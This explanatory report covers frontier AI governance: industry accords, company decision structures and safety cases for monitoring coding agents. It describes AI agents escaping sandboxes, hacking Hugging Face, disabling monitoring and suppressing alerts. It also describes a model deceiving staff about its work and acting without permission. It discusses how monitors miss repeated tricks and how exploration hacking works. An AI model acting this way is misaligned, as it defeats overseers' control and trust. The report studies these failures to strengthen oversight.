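As of September, the working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already does some testing. It had not settled on a definition of a frontier model, and it did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first assessments. Some people in the industry worried that the standards could become a barrier to competitors. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body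 By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

The authority could be useful to an oversight committee even without penalties. If it specified how to test a monitor, including how many actions to plant and what kinds, a committee could compare its company's results with other companies' results. But the accord's signatories are supposed to have their own minimum standards by 31 January, quite possibly before the authority exists.

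### How much a voluntary promise is worth

The main criticism of the accord, set out in the National Law Review, is that it has no legal force or penalties and no agency supervises it. The accord doesn't specify what auditors must test, what qualifications they need, how independent they must be or whether anyone will publish their findings. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

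For oversight, the lack of a technical standard is probably the most serious of these gaps. Without one, a company whose monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and a company whose monitor misses 30% could both pass an audit, and penalties would not help much because nobody would have defined a failure.

Defenders reply that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. The National Law Review itself accepts that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a specification of how to build a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a similar case for the state transparency laws. Experience with monitoring supports this argument. In 2025, a rule requiring companies to read their models' chains of thought would have seemed sensible, but models have since become better at reasoning without writing it down, so the rule would now provide a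 weaker check.

However, regulators could leave the choice of method open and still require a company to report its monitors' miss rate and the number and variety of planted actions used to measure it. A need for flexibility also doesn't explain the absence of penalties. SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks but penalises companies that break them, and AEI is defending laws that make transparency mandatory. California's auditor laws likewise set rules for auditors without prescribing how to build a model.

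Another reply is that a public promise can become enforceable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that break their public commitments. On this view, the accord lets the government enforce those commitments without a new law.

A lawsuit in California is testing a similar idea under state law. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from an offline environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that OpenAI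 assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive. He cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

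The court has yet to rule, but the allegations suggest which promises could be enforced this way. An assurance of constant oversight can be checked against the company's logs. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove false, and the Cato Institute asks which agency or document would decide what the word means. The accord's vague wording lets it adapt to new technology but also makes it harder to enforce. Its clearest obligations are the ones with dates. A company that has no external auditor on 1 January 2027 will clearly have broken its commitment, but a company that hires a poor auditor will still have met it.

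Promises also can't be enforced against a company that made none. The Cato Institute raises the case of a new frontier developer that never signs the accord and ignores it. A court might treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, but that would take time. SB 53 would bind such a developer as soon as it met the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the EU's AI Act would apply once the developer offered a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

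## Who decides inside the companies, and who can stop the work

A company's own people decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, whatever the company has promised outsiders. Suppose the engineer's company finds the extra account in the 6,000-line change and then learns that its monitor often misses such edits. The engineer can reject the change, and an on-call team can stop the agent. But only senior people can withdraw the model from everyone else in the company or halt the training of its successor, and they usually want the work to go ahead.

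METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies and lists accountability among the elements they share, but every company arranges it differently.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy | The board, through its general powers; an independent trust elects most of its members |
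| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group, which also makes a recommendation | The chief executive or a delegate | A safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company |
| Google DeepMind | Its own researchers | Internal safety councils | Senior management and the board of its parent, Alphabet |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | The chief executive, who controls most shareholder votes, and the board |

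### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which sets out the risks of its models and its reasons for proceeding. Each report goes through four steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weak methods and missing evidence.
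3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the criticisms. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for training or release that depend on it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission.

The board and the Trust therefore learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. They do see the staff's criticisms, which can include objections the executives rejected. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director.

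If Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally before its next report is due, it has to explain in that report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose, plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Suppose Anthropic's monitors missed a tenth of attempted sabotage. The two executives could approve the report on their own if the justification for proceeding was that the models almost never attempt sabotage. If the justification was instead that the danger was high but stopping would only let less careful companies take the lead, the board and the Trust would also have to approve it.

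A change Anthropic made to its policy in February 2026 makes this rule important. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

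A weakness of the rule is that the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. That officer is one of the two executives who would otherwise approve the report, and apparently also judges whether comparison with competitors plays a "major role".

The Trust's main power is over Anthropic's board. It appoints and can remove four of the seven directors, and it is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that the board have the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Without one, directors who objected to a release would have to rely on their general authority over executives, and ultimately on replacing them, which would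 be a drastic response to a disagreement about one monitor's miss rate.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that the Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's own safety leaders, can recommend release or ask for further tests or stronger protections. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place then decides.

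The Safety and Security Committee can intervene after that. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, it had four members: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) still described a four-person panel under Kolter that November.

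The committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The committee belongs to the foundation's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The commercial company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

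The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up models many other times, and that it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence from any of the four companies that a body above management can slow a release. How much it proves is hard to tell, because the public has no details of when or why the committee acted, and OpenAI may have lost little from the delays.

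Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee the company closely. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. Without such staff, they would depend on management for the evidence they need to overrule it.

The two boards also overlap almost completely. Until September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial company's board. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original papers on debate and iterated amplification, then joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer on the company's. The restructuring gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who serves only the foundation, and his appointment appears to meet that condition. Two other new directors sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

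It is also unclear how much control the committee has over work before a release. Its remit covers model development, but the strongest of its publicly described powers is to halt a release. It could perhaps require a pause in training as a change to safety procedures. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the terms that define the committee's authority, as Not For Private Gain has asked.

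Below the committee, OpenAI has brought safety and research closer together. Since July 2026, its safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to chief research officer Mark Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Chen wrote in a memo announcing the change that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company also broke up its preparedness team, the third safety structure it has dismantled.

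This arrangement may help safety staff influence a model early in its development. But one executive is now responsible for both the pace of research and the people most likely to want to slow it. The EU's Code of Practice suggests keeping these roles separate.

OpenAI has proposed more formal approvals for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines call for approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. Zvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

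OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework leaves out the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule that the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If so, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking the framework that SB 53 enforces.

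### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind leaves these decisions to internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company writes a response plan when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, and bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. If a model has reached that level, the company can release it generally only after a governance body judges the written argument for its safety adequate. In September 2025, Google extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. This is useful for a coding agent like the one that wrote the 6,000-line change, because it can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

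Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves the decision to senior managers, who consider assessments by internal and outside experts. In the framework, Meta commits to stop developing a model that would pose a critical risk the company cannot reduce.

Neither Meta nor Alphabet has an equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's foundation, so a dispute would go to ordinary management and then to the board. Founders have great influence over both boards, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half at Alphabet. The White House accord asks for independent board committees by 31 January. These could give directors a more regular part in such decisions, but they would not change the founders' share of the votes.

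### OpenAI's decisions after July

In July, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face after staff had made several decisions without any known involvement by the committee. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

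OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, so the people who could have stopped the tests lacked some of the evidence most likely to persuade them to do so. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

After the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At that level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that the company paused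 any Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until late August.

OpenAI described the evidence for these steps in some detail, but did not name the people who took them. Under the framework, the advisory group should have made a recommendation and management should have decided, but they had no agreed standard to apply. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework.

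The August rules also reversed the burden of proof for people on call. In June, responders let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now they must pause the activity if they are still unsure after a top-priority alert. Control Room, the service that can end research jobs, has a similar default. Raj reports that if it fails, the system refuses all requests from research jobs for model output.

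OpenAI had a more specific reason for its pause in September, which came after the training run where a model reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not get out and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did get out, and monitoring detected the breach.

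OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour.

A written assumption gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop before anyone had shown serious harm, though public pressure may also have contributed. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Condon attributes the decision to the company as a whole, so the report does not show whether the committee had any part in it.

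A few days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own alignment tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe, according to the passages Zvi quotes.

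Safety researchers' findings clearly mattered in this case. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to hold back a coding agent that misreports its work. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers wanted and only the safety staff opposed.

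### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

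Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans that follow from a risk assessment, so they would not normally have needed approval from the board or the Trust. WPXI's report mentions neither body and does not describe a test that the security and alignment work must pass before training starts.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and the company alone judges when the work is ready. The post also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October, and had said the reason was to protect the model from theft. That filing is the strongest evidence that the delay is real because, as the post acknowledges,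 false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic still released products on schedule, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic probably lost more ground earlier, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei has said that this likely gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

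### Whether formal authority survives pressure

The companies announced all these pauses as their own decisions, and nobody has reported that a board imposed one on unwilling executives. The best-known attempt by an AI company's board to overrule its chief executive failed. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

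An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The crisis is still relevant to a safety dispute because the directors lost even though they had clear legal authority and the investors had no vote on who sat on the board. They lost because the company could not function without its staff, who supported Altman.

Anthropic's share structure also gives it strong protection against pressure from investors. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. When Anthropic went public on 19 November, new investors therefore gained almost no power to demand faster releases. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the founders have pledged to give away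 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. They could then have much less money at stake in a decision to delay a model.

The structure is less certain to work against the founders themselves. If Amodei wanted to release a model and the four directors chosen by the Trust disagreed, those directors would have a majority on the board. But the founders could threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, as happened at OpenAI. The trustees would then have to support their directors through a crisis that might destroy the company. Frazier calls reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders helped to select the first trustees, which could help preserve the company's mission but also raises doubts about the trustees' independence.

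The stock market has not yet put much pressure on Anthropic over safety. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the decision. Investors might react very differently if the company cancelled a profitable model.

OpenAI's committee may be in a better position than the board of 2023, because it can hold back one model without firing anyone. A delay of a few weeks gives employees much less reason to revolt than the loss of their chief executive. Kolter's account that delays met no pushback fits this view. But Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that directors who also sit on the commercial board will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI reportedly plans its own share offering in 2027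 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the committee will keep its rights afterward.

Both companies point to their records in reply. OpenAI wrote in November that it was pausing training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also said its new requirements were slowing releases. In an essay that Zvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

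Amodei also accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants a law that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Under such a law, neither a chief executive nor a staff revolt could overturn a decision to stop.

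## The written argument that oversight is adequate

Executives who decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough can rarely check those safeguards themselves, so they rely on a written argument. Safety researchers increasingly want companies to write it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic and OpenAI now produce documents of roughly this kind.

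### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aircraft and car makers also use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

A case starts with a top claim about one system in one setting. A usable claim specifies the model, who uses it, what it can access, for how long, and how much harm would be too much. "The coding agent is safe" is too broad to defend. The case then divides the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each one with evidence such as test results or logs. It must also explain why the evidence supports the sub-claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system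 poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim.

The authors should also list their assumptions and the doubts that, if justified, would defeat the argument. In sketches from 2024, Anthropic said that a safety case should be clear and checkable, and ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

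### A small case for a coding agent

Suppose the engineer's company wants to show that its monitoring is adequate. Its top claim is that from January to March 2027, while its own engineers use the agent on its customer software, at most two harmful changes will reach customers. The numbers here are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits about 10 harmful changes a quarter | The monitor caught 9 last quarter | The monitor missed many more |
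| The monitor sees 99% of the agent's work | Its records match the company's computing logs | A setting switches off both |
| It flags 90% of the harmful changes it sees (weakest step) | It caught 270 of 300 planted changes | Real harmful changes are harder to spot |
| People stop 95% of flagged changes in time | Timed drills | Real alerts arrive in larger numbers |

The chance of stopping a harmful change is

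0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85

so about 1.5 of the 10 get through, and the top claim holds.

The third step is the weakest because planted changes may not resemble real ones, and because the first step also depends on it. If the monitor flags only half of the harmful changes it reviews, the 9 it caught imply about 18 attempts instead of 10. The chance of stopping each one falls to 47%, and between 9 and 10 get through. This one wrong figure multiplies the harm by six without changing the monitor's records.

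Companies have some evidence for this step. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July's attack on Hugging Face through its expanded monitoring, and Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, they broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one incident, which OpenAI already knew about when it expanded the monitoring.

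The second step could fail, as a similar assumption did at Anthropic. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a setting, meant only for staff, that switched off the company's bioweapon filters and their logging. The setting affected platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated model outputs, and no one noticed for eleven months. Anthropic could find the affected conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

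Even with a sound case of this kind, the engineer would not know whether to approve the 6,000-line change, because it could be one of the two harmful changes that the top claim allows.

### A case built on debate

A company could also argue that the model is honest enough to need less watching. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need. The paper's hypothetical example is an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, and the danger is sabotage, such as producing false results.

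The agent runs as two copies. One answers developers' questions but cannot run code. The other works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Training uses the prover-estimator form of debate and continues while the agent is in use.

The arrangement is meant to be low-stakes, which means that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the delay before retraining corrects the model, then after T decisions the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most some fixed multiple of

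ρ × k × √T

Increasing the number of decisions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies this limit on the total shortfall by ten, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. The result assumes a perfect training objective, which debate would have to approximate.

The argument needs four claims:

| Claim | Support offered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | Training rewards good play | A way to show that the models are not holding back |
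| 2. Debaters that play this well make mistakes in only a small share of cases | The theory of prover-estimator debate | Evidence that real arguments are stable and human verdicts reliable enough |
| 3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the agent is in use | Continued training on new work | Proof that the first two claims keep holding as the work changes |
| 4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, regular resets and a restricted range of questions | Proof that the isolation holds |

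The first claim has the least support. A debater might avoid a strong counter-argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that the models are not giving up much reward in this way, but say nobody yet knows how to get one. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward does not fall much, the prover was probably not holding back.

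The second claim rests on a theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, not yet on experiments with language models. When an argument is unstable, Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer. That is safe, but it would make the agent much less useful if it happened often.

The fourth claim looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because OpenAI's models got out of an offline environment in July and reached the live internet during training in September. The claim also fits the engineer's agent badly, because that agent works on customer software. One bad edit to an access list could expose every customer's records, so an error rate of one in a thousand might still be too high.

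Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument from their sketch. They see it mainly as a guide to the research that is still needed, and suggest combining it with independent arguments based on tests or on models' internal activity.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic doesn't call its Risk Reports safety cases, but their treatment of misalignment has the same structure. The latest is its *Risk Report* for August 2026, which runs to 186 pages. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what each report must contain:

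| Required content | In the August report |
|---|---|
| Which threats the company assesses, and why | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons |
| Evidence of what each model can do and how it behaves | Covers Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable "Model 2", which only Anthropic uses |
| Safeguards and how well they work | An appendix on monitoring inside the company, including tests of the monitors and their limitations |
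| Remaining risk from each threat, and overall | "Low" for misalignment |
| Whether the benefits justify the risks | A section on the benefits of Anthropic's work as a frontier company |
| Plans for monitoring and reducing the risks | A look ahead to what would undermine the argument |
| Departures from earlier safety practice | The eleven months without bioweapon filters on contractors' platforms |

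Anthropic must also discuss any riskier models it began using internally since the last report, any missed goals on its public safety roadmap, and anything else that matters to the analysis. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must compare their abilities and safeguards with those of its own models, explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

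For misalignment, Anthropic distinguishes known faults, unknown faults that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown faults that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

and the total is the sum of the three. Eight claims support the conclusion that this total is low:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without detection.
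2. Expected harm from known faults is low.
3. Severe unknown faults that appear widely are very unlikely.
4. Expected harm from severe unknown faults that appear only in particular situations is low.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the faults in claims 2 and 4.
6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the faults in claim 3.
7. The eight routes to catastrophe that it examined, such as planting backdoors in code, are enough to judge the risk.
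8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

*making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that reconstructs the argument, calls claim 1 the most important. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if its models could not hide the signs. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. The same problem arises in the invented case, where a wrong detection rate made the number of attempts look small.

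The evidence for claim 1 is that the models do badly when tested on hidden reasoning, leaving things out of their chains of thought, and disguising their actions. The report describes the situation as of 15 July. UK AISI has since found that recent models from several companies are getting better at the first two, so this claim probably needs to be checked most often.

Part of claim 5 is an argument in four steps. A model that wanted to cause serious harm would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then act. If a monitor catches half of all attempts and its misses are independent, it will catch at least one of ten attempts 99.9% of the time. But if the model uses the same trick ten times, the monitor may miss all ten. The argument is also weak where a single attempt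 is enough, as with the access list.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi gives a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice misconduct by its models. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Zvi also doubts that a monitor would distinguish dangerous misconduct from the minor misconduct that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

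Taken together, the eight claims would support a rating of "very low". Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI ties its safety cases to decisions about particular models. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

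The technical part asks for evidence about the whole training process. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should:

- remove tasks that reward cheating, and keep automated graders from reading the chain of thought;
- measure how often models recognise tests, and set a level at which training has to stop;
- have models from the training run attack their own sandbox, so that staff can close any gaps;
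- store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines also call for written dissents and an account of the remaining risk. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that the leaders responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives the people who want the run to go ahead a personal reason to get the argument right, but it may also discourage them from recording doubts.

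By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups now assessing OpenAI's models, will examine four claims that resemble Anthropic's. Zvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, models have not attempted it inside the company, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last claim serves the same purpose as Anthropic's claim 1.

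A safety case for one training run can lead the company to stop that run, whereas a Risk Report comes out every few months and covers decisions the company has often already made. Anthropic's approach has the advantage of publishing a whole argument, so outsiders can attack particular steps, as Zvi does. OpenAI's published guidelines describe what kinds of evidence to expect, but not how strong the evidence is for any given run.

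### The critique from safety engineering

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that AI researchers had borrowed the safety case's name and reputation but left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs about finished models, to justify deployment. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

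An engineer of this school would want to know whether training ever rewarded the coding agent for getting around permission checks, and what the company did about it. The small case above takes the agent's behaviour as given and addresses only whether the monitor will catch it.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they begin with the training data. But they cover only reinforcement learning and leave deployment to other reviews, and Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a system's life into separate cases. A weakness in training may be acceptable only because of a safeguard in deployment, so somebody has to consider the two together.

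They also want companies to state the risk that remains. In British safety regulation, the person responsible has to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The engineer's company would fail this test even if its top claim were true, because it accepts up to two harmful changes a quarter when it could, with little effort, require a person to approve every edit to an access list.

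Frontier AI has very few of the standards that help other industries settle such questions. It isn't even clear which harms a case should cover. Feakins and colleagues point out that some researchers count only catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. A case limited to those would not cover an exposed customer database.

### Arguing toward a chosen conclusion

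Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only endorse a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone asked to show that a monitor is adequate will tend to look for reasons that it is, and by then the company has usually spent a great deal on the model.

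The August report offers some support for this worry. Zvi finds that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection without changing its conclusion. He also thinks claim 7 is weak because Anthropic itself listed the eight routes to catastrophe and then explained why each was unlikely. The list would be better evidence if someone else had written it after Anthropic chose its safeguards.

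Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's complaint applies to bad safety cases, and that a good one guides evidence collection from the start because developers can see from each unsupported sub-claim what they still have to find out. Feakins and colleagues do not accuse AI researchers of setting out to write documents that merely confirm a decision, and they find the researchers' testing methods rigorous. Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a good example of this use of a safety case, since they end by rejecting their own argument as too weak for now, although they were not asking for permission to deploy anything.

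A company can also publish arguments against its own conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR. METR has since also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. That report includes a critique by Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents. According to the Russian report, the model judged the August report mostly candid, but found one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and objected that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

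That criticism is more useful than a general statement of limitations because it is specific enough for a reader to act on. A model's review of a report about its own safety is still a poor substitute for a person's, because the model may share the faults it is supposed to find. A company can also publish an objection without answering it. The engineer's company could print a dissent arguing that its planted changes were too easy, and go ahead without testing harder ones.

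### When a safety case stops applying

A written case can specify what would void it. For the coding agent, the company might decide that the case lapses if the agent gets a new model or access to another system, or if the company finds more than two harmful changes in a quarter. The first two conditions are easy to check, but the third could be met too late, since the company might not discover a harmful change until customer records had leaked.

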